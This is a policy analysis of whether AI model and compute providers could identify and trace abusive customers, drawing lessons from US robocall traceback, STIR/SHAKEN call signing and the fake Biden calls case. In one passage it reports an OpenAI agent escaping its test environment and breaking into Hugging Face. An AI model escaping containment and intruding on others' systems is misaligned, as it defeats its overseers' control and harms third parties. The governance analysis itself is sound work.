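# Can AI model and compute providers identify and trace customers who misuse their services? The evidence from telephone traceback

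## What would AI providers be asked to do?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a company to establish who a customer is, before or while serving them, and to keep a record of it. The idea comes from banking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) explains that US law requires banks to identify each customer, find the people who ultimately own or control a corporate customer, examine risky customers more closely, keep monitoring accounts, and report suspicious activity to the government.

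Telephone companies in the United States now have to know who their callers are, sign calls digitally to vouch for the number shown, and help with traceback, which means following an abusive call back, one company at a time, to the customer who started it. Some researchers want AI model providers and compute providers to do something similar. A model provider, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) or Anthropic (Claude), runs an AI model and sells access to it through an app or an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model. A compute provider, usually a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, rents out the computers on which other people train or run AI.

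### Four acts

A provider under such a duty would have to do four things: identify the customer at sign-up, link each request to that customer, trace abuse found outside its service back to the request behind it, and act on the result. Providers are much better placed to do some of these than others.

Providers would be asked to identify their customers through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes KYC for cloud computing as tying access to a verified identity, a declared purpose and records that an outsider can audit. An email address and a working payment card would not meet that standard.

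Linking is probably the easiest job, at least when the customer deals with the provider directly, since providers need usage records for billing anyway. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models in use and found that all four vendors in the sample (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) had account identification and request tracing in commercial service. The paper rightly separates this from full KYC, because a log leads to an account but doesn't by itself identify the person behind it.

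The first difficulty is tracing. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions such as sending messages or probing websites. The victim of a harmful agent can't see which account is running it, and the model provider, which has the account and the logs, can't see the harm. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from OpenAI's closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its test. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to step in, and the link emerged only when the two investigations met.

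Chocron and colleagues think investigators can solve such cases one at a time, using platform records, financial trails and court orders, but can't keep up with many of them. The proposed remedy is to plant a marker, such as a made-up reference code, in something the agent will read, and then have the provider search a narrow stretch of its logs for it. This works only while the agent is still active and reading, so it would do little for someone who discovers a fraud a month later.

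The provider then has to act. It can warn the customer, or slow, suspend or end the service, and it can preserve evidence for the police. Telephone companies already take some of these steps. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, says in its *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) that 69% of completed tracebacks in 2024 ended with a warning to the caller or a disconnection, down from 84% the year before.

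These jobs depend on one another. A quick trace is of little use if it leads to an account that someone opened under a false name, and verifying a customer's identity doesn't help an investigator if the provider has since deleted the log.

### Two chains

A caller buys service from an originating provider, which puts the call on the telephone network. Intermediate carriers then pass the call along until it reaches the carrier of the person being called. Each company along the way is called a hop. The FCC has designated the Industry Traceback Group (ITG) to run traceback. Its tracebacks in 2024 averaged 4.9 hops (ITG, 2025).

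Traceback follows the chain of providers in reverse. The ITG notifies the called person's carrier. That carrier looks up the company that sent it the call, its upstream provider, and enters the company's name in an online portal. The upstream provider does the same, and so on until the ITG reaches the originating provider or can trace the call no further.

AI has a similar chain, though a less tidy one. A cloud company supplies the computers. A model developer trains a model on them and sells access. Some customers use the model themselves. Others build an app on it or resell the access, and the end user may deal only with the app or the reseller. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes both routes and gives an example of how fast the middle of the chain can grow. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which offers OpenAI's models to other organisations,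 went from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

The AI supply chain is also less linear than the telephone chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 13,000 public documents and identifies about 9,700 organisations in the wider AI business, from chip makers to investors. Cen and colleagues warn that public documents omit private deals. One firm often has several roles, as when a cloud company also trains models and distributes apps. They also note that when many organisations jointly produce a service, responsibility for what goes wrong is split among them.

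Some resellers do not appear to be companies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. At least eight of the services it lists showed no legal entity and named an individual as the payee. Such a reseller can look like an ordinary customer to a model provider, even when many other people are using the model through it.

Writers on AI supply chains use "upstream" to mean towards the cloud company and the chip maker, away from the user. In telephony it means towards the caller, because a company's upstream provider is the one that hands it the traffic. Traceback follows the traffic, so for tracing purposes a reseller that passes on its users' requests is the model provider's upstream provider, even though a supply-chain diagram would put it downstream.

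An AI traceback also has no obvious first company to ask. A telephone traceback can start with the victim's own carrier, which handled the scam call. A request to an AI model ends at the model. If the answer is then used in a scam email, the victim has no connection to any company in the AI chain, and may not know that a model was involved, or whose it was.

### Renting computers and sending requests

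KYC for AI can apply to customers who rent computers to train or run a model, or to customers who send requests to a model that someone else runs. Much of the early policy writing concerns the renters. Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only above a threshold of computing power, set at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at an estimated cost of $50 million. They expected it to cover a handful of models, and they left the everyday use of finished models out of their discussion. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) likewise excludes services that sell access to ready-made models from its definition of a compute provider.

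A compute provider knows how many hours of chip time a customer has bought and how the chips are connected. Heim and colleagues argue that this information would probably let the provider tell whether the customer is training a model or running one, and estimate how much computing the job used. The provider generally can't see what the job is for, so a customer's declared purpose is hard to check. Privacy is part of what cloud companies sell, and some offer "confidential" services that make it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data.

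The model provider is in nearly the opposite position. It handles the content of every request and answer, though it does not see what the customer's software does with the answer. But it may not know for certain who is asking. Ansari points out that KYC for computing power usually deals with large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas a model provider receives a great many small requests, many of them generated by software. The same legal duty would therefore need a different design for model providers.

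There is a gap between the two. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without an account with its developer. If a person rents a modest machine and runs such a model on it, no model provider has a log of the use. The compute provider is then the only company that could identify them, and a job of that size would fall far below Egan and Heim's threshold. If the person owns the machine, there is no compute provider either. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents that run entirely on their operator's own infrastructure from their method, but include open-weight models that a hosting company serves to account holders.

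### The kinds of misuse

What a trace would need depends a good deal on the misuse.

Fraud usually has a victim who can show the messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam run from Cambodia, in which a fake dating agency targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers combined typed requests to ChatGPT with an automated chatbot, and OpenAI banned their accounts. To trace a victim's messages to accounts like these, an investigator would need the text and timing of the messages and a provider willing to search its logs for them. The payment trail would probably matter as much.

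Hacking leaves technical traces on the attacked system, but these rarely show which AI model was used. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts using ChatGPT to develop malicious software. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups partly because it saw the users post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel used by those groups, but providers can't rely on finding such posts. Tracing an attack would require matching times and samples from the victim against a provider's logs, and sometimes against the logs of more than one provider. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who used both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that abusers may use different models at different stages of an operation, so that one company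 sees only part of it.

Requests for help with weapons differ from the other cases because the aim is to intervene before any harm is done, when there may be no victim or incident to trace back from. The provider itself would have to notice the request. It would then need a real name and location to give the authorities, since closing an account would not stop someone who is planning a poisoning. Egan and Heim concede that a compute threshold would miss part of this problem, because some specialised models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons need little computing power.

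Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is a common and legitimate technique, but it is misuse when it breaks the provider's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for any single account. The provider is the victim, so it doesn't need an outside report, but it must work out that thousands of seemingly unrelated accounts belong to one customer. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic did this using request metadata, matching IP addresses (the network addresses from which requests arrive) and signs of shared infrastructure.

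The same accounts also broke Anthropic's rules on which countries may use Claude. Unlike the other misuse, use from a barred country may be impossible to detect from the text of a request, because the request itself can be innocent. A trace would need to establish where the customer is and who owns or controls the business, and an IP address alone can't establish either. For this reason, Egan and Heim's list of warning signs for compute customers includes ownership, board members' ties and unclear sources of funding.

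### Why telephones, and what to test

Governments have made private companies act as gatekeepers in several industries. Heim and colleagues mention banks and airlines, which verify passengers and refuse boarding. Telephony is a closer match for the tracing problem, because a long chain of private companies, some of them tiny, must both identify customers and help follow a single call from one company to the next. Early on, investigators needed a separate subpoena for each company in the chain. Since January 2024, the FCC has required providers to answer a traceback request within 24 hours. AI tracing, as Chocron and colleagues describe it, closely resembles telephone tracing when investigators still needed those subpoenas.

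The other reason is that traceback has been measured. Congress requires a yearly public report, and the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026) sets out what it must include, such as the names of companies that took part and of those that refused, and any reasons they gave for refusing. The ITG had run 17,030 tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls by the end of 2024, with figures for hops, unresponsive companies and callers cut off. But the ITG picks which calls to trace, so its percentages describe the traced calls and not illegal calling as a whole.

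Four tests follow from this. The simplest is speed, meaning how long it takes to identify the customer behind an abuse and whether that happens in time to stop it. In the FCC's experience, investigations take longer when a call has passed through more providers.

Another question is whether a company's assurances about its customers are reliable. In telephony, these assurances are called attestations and are graded from A (the strongest) to C. AI has the same problem wherever a model provider sells through a reseller, because the provider then depends on what the reseller knows about the user and chooses to pass on.

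A third test is resistance to shell customers, meaning accounts or companies set up, borrowed or bought to hide who is using the service. The experience of banks is worrying. Egan and Heim write that shell companies made money-laundering rules harder to enforce, and that when banks had to report cash dealings above $10,000 a day, people split their transactions to stay under the threshold.

The last problem is harm to innocent people. A provider can wrongly flag, block or ban lawful customers or requests (false positives), and everyone whose requests it logs and searches loses some privacy. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) raises the privacy concern about methods for tracking models in use, and Ansari thinks it is greater for individual requests than for training runs, because requests can reveal so much about the person making them. The telephone figures on false positives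 are limited. The ITG's yearly letter gives the share of completed tracebacks in which a provider warned or disconnected the caller, but not how many of those callers had done nothing wrong.

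## How were telephone carriers made to identify callers and trace calls?

The number that appears on a ringing phone comes from the caller's side, and for a long time American carriers passed it along without checking. That mattered less when calls were expensive, but calling over the internet (voice over internet protocol, or VoIP) made it cheap to dial thousands of people and show them a false, or "spoofed", number. Some spoofing is legal, as when a business shows its main line instead of the line it is calling from, so a blanket ban would not have worked. Carriers had to find out who was calling and whether that person had a right to the number.

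### The TRACED Act

Most of the present system began with the TRACED Act, which became law at the end of December 2019. The Act required the FCC to make carriers deploy a call-signing system, STIR/SHAKEN, on the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. Carriers could get more time if the deadline caused undue hardship or if they still ran older equipment (FCC, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database*, 2026), but those given more time had to run a programme to limit illegal robocalls.

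The Act also required the FCC to register a single industry consortium to run traceback, which is how the ITG got its official role. It further required the FCC to consider making companies that receive telephone numbers "take sufficient steps to know the identity of the customers" (quoted in a later order, FCC 2025).

Congress didn't spell out what those steps were. It left that to the FCC, and the FCC at first left it to the carriers.

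### Signing a call

STIR/SHAKEN lets one carrier vouch for a call and another check who vouched for it. When a customer places a call, the originating provider attaches a token to the message that sets up the call. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), the token carries the provider's name and digital signature, the calling number, and an attestation level of A, B or C. Under the technical standard, it also carries the number dialled, a time stamp, and an identifier that helps the provider work out later where the call entered its network.

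The token then travels with the call, through any intermediate carriers, to the recipient's carrier. That carrier looks up the signer's public key and uses it to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the token. It can then feed the result into software that blocks calls or labels them as likely spam.

The grades work like this:

- **A:** the provider knows its customer and has established that the customer may use the number shown.
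- **B:** the provider knows its customer but has not established a right to the number.
- **C:** the call entered the network through this provider, which can't vouch for the caller. This is typical of calls arriving from abroad.

A provider needs a digital certificate to sign calls. The Governance Authority sets the conditions for getting and losing a certificate. It also chooses the Policy Administrator, currently the company iconectiv, which gives each eligible provider a credential. The provider uses this credential to get a certificate from one of 11 approved Certification Authorities. Certificates expire, so the provider must periodically show that it is still authorised. A provider may hire another firm to sign its calls, but the firm must use the provider's certificate, and the provider must decide the grade itself.

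A valid signature therefore proves which company vouched for the call, but not that the company checked anything, because the grade is the company's own claim about its customer. A call can also lose its signature if it crosses an older part of the telephone system, because STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks.

### The register

The FCC opened the Robocall Mitigation Database (RMD) in April 2021. At first, only the companies at the two ends of a call had to file, mainly to declare whether they had adopted STIR/SHAKEN fully, partly or not at all. The FCC now requires every company in the chain to file, including those that resell VoIP or mobile service without owning a network. Each company submits its business details and a plan describing how it limits illegal calls. The database holds over 11,000 filings, which the public can read online.

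The RMD has force because a carrier may accept calls directly from another provider only if that provider's filing appears in it. When the FCC removes a filing, the carriers that deal with the company must stop taking its calls, which in effect cuts it off from the US telephone network. The FCC can do this without going to court and without the company's cooperation.

So far the FCC has used this power mostly against providers with deficient filings. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said in July 2026 that the agency had removed nearly 1,400 providers for this reason the previous summer (FCC, 2026). Keith (2026), in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*, gives a total of more than 1,400 removals between January 2025 and mid-November 2026. Removals for other reasons must therefore have been a small share.

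### Knowing the customer, and the company before you

The know-your-customer (KYC) rule for telephony dates from 2020 and is very short. An originating provider must take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop new and renewing customers from placing illegal calls, including knowing who those customers are and exercising due diligence. According to the FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), the agency chose not to mandate particular measures, so providers could use any that worked, as long as they knew their customers. The FCC did advise them to be careful with customers who wanted to place calls in large volumes.

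Most companies in a call's path never deal with the caller, so a KYC duty would mean little for them. Instead, they must know their upstream provider: each must take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the company handing it traffic isn't using it to carry a high volume of illegal calls. This standard is looser because it doesn't cover every illegal call, but it gives a carrier a reason to look hard at a cheap new supplier of traffic. The carrier must also describe in its RMD filing how it vets its suppliers.

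Neither rule tells a company to ask for a passport or a company registration number.

### Following one call back

Suppose a woman reports a call from someone posing as her bank. The useful facts are her number, the number on her screen, and the date and time of the call, preferably to the minute. A recording helps show that the call was probably illegal. If the ITG takes the case, it enters these details in its portal and notifies her carrier.

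Her carrier searches its call records for a call to her number at that time. The number on her screen may be false, but the record also shows which company passed on the call. That company runs the same search, and so does each one before it, until one reports that the call came from its own customer. It then gives the customer's name and contact details and reports what it has done about them.

A signed call can be easier to trace because the signature identifies the company that vouched for it. The FCC notes that traceback relies partly on STIR/SHAKEN data and on filings in the Robocall Mitigation Database, which investigators can also use to find contact details for unfamiliar companies.

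The 24-hour deadline applies to each company in turn, and covers requests from the FCC and law enforcement as well as from the ITG. The rule allows extra time for nights, weekends and public holidays. Tracing a call through five companies could therefore take a working week even if all five met the deadline, though many companies answer faster.

If a company doesn't answer, the trace normally stops there, because only that company's records show where it got the call. The ITG can report the company to the FCC for not responding. On 13 November 2026 the FCC removed eight providers from the RMD after they failed to respond to multiple requests, and Keith reports that other carriers had two days to block all traffic from them. Removal punishes the company and probably frightens others into answering, but it doesn't identify the caller.

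Even a completed trace only gets as far as the originating provider's customer, and the customer may be somebody else's supplier.

### The fake Biden calls

That happened in the best-known American case of a robocall made with AI. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to save their vote for November instead of voting in the primary. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with the call.

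Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden for the Democratic nomination, though the Phillips campaign denied any part in the calls. Kramer paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with software from ElevenLabs, an AI voice company. He hired Voice Broadcasting Corporation, a Texas company, to send it out, and that company routed the calls through Life Corporation, also in Texas. Life Corporation was a customer of Lingo Telecom, the originating provider that put the calls on the public network. So there were two companies between Kramer and the carrier that vouched for his calls.

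By signing the calls with an A, Lingo told every carrier down the line that it knew the customer and had established the customer's right to use the number. The number was Sullivan's. Lingo had relied on Life Corporation's general assurances without checking for itself whether the caller could use that number. The FCC blamed "a failure to utilize reasonable 'Know Your Customer' (KYC) protocols", but it accused Lingo of breaking the rule on call signing.

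The ITG successfully traced the calls to Lingo, and Lingo named Life Corporation. On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, New Hampshire's attorney general publicly identified Life Corporation as their source and the FCC sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter. The public learned Kramer's name from the magician's account to NBC News rather than from the trace. NBC published the story on 23 February, and Kramer admitted his role two days later.

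Because the recording was widely played in the news, Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic speech, could analyse it separately from the telephone trace. Pindrop concluded that it came from ElevenLabs' software. On 26 January Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account of the user responsible. Investigators had not yet publicly named anyone in the telephone chain. However, the account led only to the person who made the recording, not to the man who ordered it.

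In May 2024 the FCC proposed to fine Lingo $2 million, and in August Lingo settled for $1 million and a compliance plan. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. New Hampshire prosecutors also charged him with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on all counts on 13 June 2025. He had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it. He didn't deny being behind the calls, so the acquittal wasn't due to any difficulty in identifying the caller.

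In the settlement, a document known as a consent decree, Lingo agreed to collect the following about its customers:

- the legal name of the business and where it was formed, with records to confirm both;
- proof of good standing there, no more than six months old;
- a federal employer number or business registration number, where there is one;
- a physical address and a working telephone number, again with records;
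- what the business sells or does, checked against something visible such as a website or a shop front;
- the name of the person authorised to act for it.

These checks alone probably would not have stopped the calls. Life Corporation was a real business and could presumably have produced most of the documents, and nothing on the list identifies a customer's customer. The settlement addressed the problem more directly by having Lingo agree to give an A only where it had itself supplied the number to the party making the call. Under that rule, Lingo could not have given an A to a call showing Sullivan's number, though the call might still have gone through with a lower grade.

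### Why the general duties fell short

The FCC now thinks it gave carriers too much latitude. In announcing its plan for stricter customer checks, the FCC (2026) said that some providers "are not doing enough", and that this makes it hard to hold the criminals behind the calls accountable. A rule that requires "effective" measures without naming any is difficult to enforce before harm occurs, because a careless provider can say it had a process and the regulator then has to show that the process was inadequate. Providers that check carefully also have to turn away paying customers, who may go to a competitor.

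The FCC points out that all three measures depend on providers' cooperation: STIR/SHAKEN works only if they grade calls honestly, the register only if they follow the plans they file, and traceback only if they answer requests. Transaction Network Services, which sells call-identification services, told the agency that bad actors look for the origination points with the weakest protections. If that is right, making the average carrier more careful may achieve little while a few careless ones stay connected.

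The benefit of stricter rules is harder to judge. The FCC estimates that calling scams take $850 million a year from their victims, but that figure covers all the fraud, not just the part that better checks would prevent.

### The 2026 measures

The FCC has responded with a run of proposals, only one of which had clearly become a rule by early December 2026.

| Measure | FCC action in 2026 | Status in early December |
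|---|---|---|
| Specific customer checks, with a penalty for each call | Notice adopted 30 April | Proposed |
| Checks on upstream providers and stricter attestations | Notice adopted 20 May | Proposed |
| Tighter entry to the RMD | Notice adopted 22 July | Proposed |
| Public scorecard of carriers | Comment sought 2 September | Under consultation |
| New conditions for direct access to phone numbers | Rules adopted 19 November | Final |

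**Customer checks.** The April notice would replace the open-ended KYC duty with specific requirements. Before providing service, an originating provider would have to obtain the customer's name, physical address, government-issued identification number and an alternative telephone number. If the customer wants to place calls in high volumes, the provider would also have to collect the intended use of the service and the IP address behind each call. It would have to check this information against records, such as a copy of an identity document or, for a business, its formation papers.

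Banks already collect much the same data, plus a date of birth, and keep it for five years after the account closes. The FCC suggests that carriers keep theirs for four years after the customer leaves, because the government has four years to bring a spoofing case.

The notice also describes warning signs that should prompt a closer look, such as a virtual office given as a physical address, a newly created website, or payment in cryptocurrency. A change in behaviour could also trigger a new check, for instance when a dormant account suddenly starts placing many calls. This may be more useful than a check at sign-up, because a patient fraudster can appear legitimate for the first month.

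The FCC only "seeks comment" on the list of data, meaning that it asks whether requiring providers to collect and verify the data would be a good idea, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026) summarises all this as a proposal to require it. The FCC does firmly propose a penalty, a base fine of $2,500 for each call that breaks the KYC rule. At that rate, the fines for 400 calls would equal Lingo's settlement. The FCC prefers a fine per call because a fine per customer would be the same however many illegal calls the customer made. Fines on that scale should worry an established carrier. They are less of a threat to a tiny one with no assets, and removal from the RMD probably matters more to such companies.

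Industry groups had begun objecting before the vote. The notice mentions the Voice on the Net Coalition, which represents internet telephone companies, and INCOMPAS, a trade association for competitive carriers, in connection with a different approach, in which the FCC would publish baseline expectations and providers that met them would be safe from enforcement. The Coalition is concerned about flexibility, and the FCC cites this concern alongside a letter from CTIA, the mobile industry's association. Services and customers differ in risk, and scammers change their methods faster than a regulator can change a list. This is a fair objection to any fixed list of documents, but carriers have had flexibility since 2020.

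WISPA, which represents smaller internet providers, raised concerns about the burden on small companies. The FCC cites its letter when asking whether the checks should vary by risk, since a small rural provider may have no customers who place calls in bulk. This objection seems the easiest to meet, because the notice already distinguishes high-volume callers from other callers.

The Cloud Communications Alliance wanted providers to be allowed to rely on checks that another company had already done. The FCC refused, at least for now, saying that such "KYC portability" could become a loophole and could be as hard to comply with as the original duty. The New Hampshire case illustrates the danger, since Lingo had relied on Life Corporation's word. But without portability, a legitimate business that buys service from several carriers would have to give its documents to each of them.

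The American Bankers Association, however, wrote in support of stronger checks as a way to fight fraud. The FCC asked how to protect the personal data that carriers would hold, and how to avoid making it harder for ordinary people to get a phone. It also asked whether to protect providers from enforcement if their AI tools succeed in spotting bad customers. Mondaq's *FCC sets comment deadlines in the expanded Know Your Customer rulemaking proceeding* (2026) gives 27 July as the last day for replies.

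The May proposal would set rules for a carrier's dealings with its upstream providers (the carriers that pass calls to it), similar to those the April proposal would set for customers. A carrier would have to get detailed information from each upstream provider, verify it, check whether the provider follows certain FCC rules, and monitor the provider afterwards. It would have to refuse or end service to any upstream provider that was, or was likely to be, the source of illegal calls. At present, a carrier only has to take "reasonable and effective" steps.

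The same notice would write the A, B and C grades into the FCC's rules, with requirements for earning each one. It would require the companies that directly serve callers to assign the grades, and would repeal extensions that still let some carriers delay STIR/SHAKEN. It would also have the Governance Authority, which sets the conditions for losing a certificate, oversee carriers more closely. Of the year's proposals, this one is the most relevant to Lingo's mistake, because it covers what a company must know before it vouches for a number.

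In July, the FCC issued a notice about the Robocall Mitigation Database (RMD) because bad actors could get into it, or get back in after removal. The notice aims to deter them "from entering or remaining in the database" (FCC, 2026). It covers filing requirements, screening at entry, audits, and how to find bad actors, remove them and keep them out. Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database* reports that 49 attorneys general sent the FCC suggestions. If new companies can file as easily as the FCC fears, removal is a much weaker penalty.

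The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard* (2026) instead proposes a market-based approach. The FCC would publish ratings of how well telephone companies protect their customers from illegal robocalls. The ratings might draw on complaints, enforcement actions, responses to traceback requests, and how often a company mistakenly blocks legitimate calls. The FCC stresses that the scorecard will create no new rules and that a rating will not be a finding that a company has obeyed or broken the law.

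The scorecard would rate only companies with retail customers in the United States, and aims to cover those that together serve most of the market. It would not rate companies that only carry calls for other carriers. Public embarrassment would therefore fall mainly on the large brands whose customers receive scam calls. An obscure carrier that lets the calls in may never be listed, so it has little to fear from the scorecard.

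The measure that has been adopted concerns the supply of phone numbers. VoIP companies authorised by the FCC can get numbers directly from the national numbering system, and a company with its own stock of genuine numbers has less need to spoof. The FCC had already tightened the conditions for authorisation in December 2025. Authorised companies had to file updated information within 30 days of those rules taking effect or risk losing their authorisation, and the FCC (2025) said it would look next at applicants who posed a national security risk.

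On 19 November 2026, the FCC adopted rules that require VoIP providers to make new national security certifications and go through a stricter authorisation process before they get direct access to US numbers. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reports that the requirements also apply to existing authorisation holders. In the same vote, the FCC barred three Chinese state-owned carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, from direct access, according to Mack (2026), in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*.

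A company that can't get numbers directly may be able to get them from one that can. In March 2026 the FCC (2026) considered extending the certifications to companies that resell numbers along with voice service, and tracking how resellers use those numbers. Its reason was that some of the most extensive illegal robocall schemes often involve resellers.

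## What do AI and compute providers know about their customers now?

How much an AI provider knows about a customer depends mostly on what the customer wants to use. Someone chatting with an ordinary model may have given little more than an email address. A company that wants a model for finding security flaws may have to submit registration documents, explain its work and list the network addresses it will connect from. Providers have mostly designed these checks themselves, though some proposed laws would require such checks.

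### From an email address to a passport

OpenAI asks very little of people who only use ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, new users no longer need a phone number. Developers need one to create their first API key, but not later keys. An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the customer's account. The provider also gets card details from customers who pay by card and sees the IP address of each connection.

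These details are weak evidence of identity, but an investigator can use them to find other companies that may know more. The bank that issued the card and the carrier that issued the phone number may each have checked who the customer was. An IP address usually leads to an internet provider, unless the customer connects through a service that hides their address.

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking some developers for government ID to gain "Verified Organisation" status. Singh reported in Business Standard that organisations might need this status to use certain future models, and that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, by the research firm Forrester, suggested several motives, including keeping out developers from barred countries and stopping others from copying the models. The suggested motive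 closest to traceback was connecting real identities to prompts that had slipped past the safeguards.

OpenAI now has separate checks for people and businesses, and may require either or both before a customer can use certain products or models. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person must show an original, physical ID and sometimes take a selfie that matches the ID photo. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. This should slow down anyone who wants verified accounts in bulk, because each account needs another willing person or convincing document.

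OpenAI checks only customers who want particular products or features. A business being checked gives its legal name, its address and accurate information about its activities or intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, official documents, and proof that the applicant can act for the business, and it may check the answers against government records. These requirements are close to those that Lingo Telecom accepted in its settlement over the fake Biden calls. A customer who fails the check can keep whatever access they already had.

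Anthropic has checked the identity of some Claude users since April 2026. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes the triggers only broadly: a user may have to verify when trying to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. The user must have their passport, driving licence or national identity card with them, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying a company gives its legal name, address and registration number as well as their own ID.

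An outside firm, Persona Identities, collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but keeps no copies. A live selfie makes it harder to use a stranger's passport, though it doesn't rule out forged documents or accounts that one person verifies and then hands to another.

In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester expects the checks to make it easier to connect a user's activity to one person. That is probably true for the honest majority and for careless offenders, but less so when someone breaks into a verified account. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials. In such cases, a trace would end at the victim of the theft, however carefully Anthropic had checked the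 victim's identity documents.

### Vetted access for security work

Providers check customers most closely when they want help with hacking, because defenders and attackers need many of the same skills. OpenAI started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, while a few organisations got models that refuse fewer security requests. In April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work.

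The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, on the company's own test of advanced security requests, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% of the requests for Blue customers, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95.0%. Most of the risk therefore depends on whom OpenAI admits to Red.

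OpenAI controls access with identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and signed legal statements. Since 1 September 2026 it has also required individual customers to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a password alone is not enough. The key protects against stolen accounts more than against false identities.

By late November, only businesses could apply for Red, although a few individuals had access as exceptions. OpenAI may ask applicants about their security capabilities, the work they plan to do and the account they will use. Customers need separate approval to use the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. API requests to it must use a key from an approved project and come from an IP address on an agreed list. OpenAI can therefore connect such a request to a company, a project within it and a known network.

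Daybreak customers may not resell their access or build it into a product for outsiders. This forbids the kind of middleman that stood between Lingo and Steve Kramer. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* still says the vetting measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Anthropic restricts access more tightly for Mythos, its strongest line of models for finding and exploiting security flaws. In spring 2026 it gave only about 40 organisations access to a preview, according to DigitalToday. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists three later versions, released or designated on 9 June, 31 August and 9 November, all open only to approved partners. Fable, which most people can use, runs on the same underlying models with more safeguards. A company can get to know 40 partners quite well, but not everyone who uses Fable.

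The nearest equivalents at the large clouds rely more on contracts and business accounts. Google Cloud customers who want Mythos, Fable or OpenAI's recent models must first accept Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* for each project. Google says the person who accepts it must confirm that they have authority to bind their organisation. Google also offers access to some other Claude models for security work through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Its own Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) model has looser security restrictions.

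Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. If its systems detect possible abuse, AWS may email the address on the customer's account to ask what the customer is doing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* warns that a customer who doesn't reply may lose access. The FCC makes a similar threat to telephone companies that ignore traceback requests.

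### What the logs hold

An API key can be traced to a project and then to a customer's account. OpenAI also gives requests an ID. When a Daybreak customer reports a failed request, OpenAI asks for the ID, the time and the time zone, which are similar to the details the Industry Traceback Group needs about a call. The customer has these details, but someone who received a scam email written with the model has only the email.

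An AI trace therefore depends on the text far more than a telephone trace does. The provider has to search every answer it gave for the one that contained the email's words, and it can do that only if it kept those answers.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its API for up to 30 days by default. The logs may include prompts, responses and the results of automated safety checks. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

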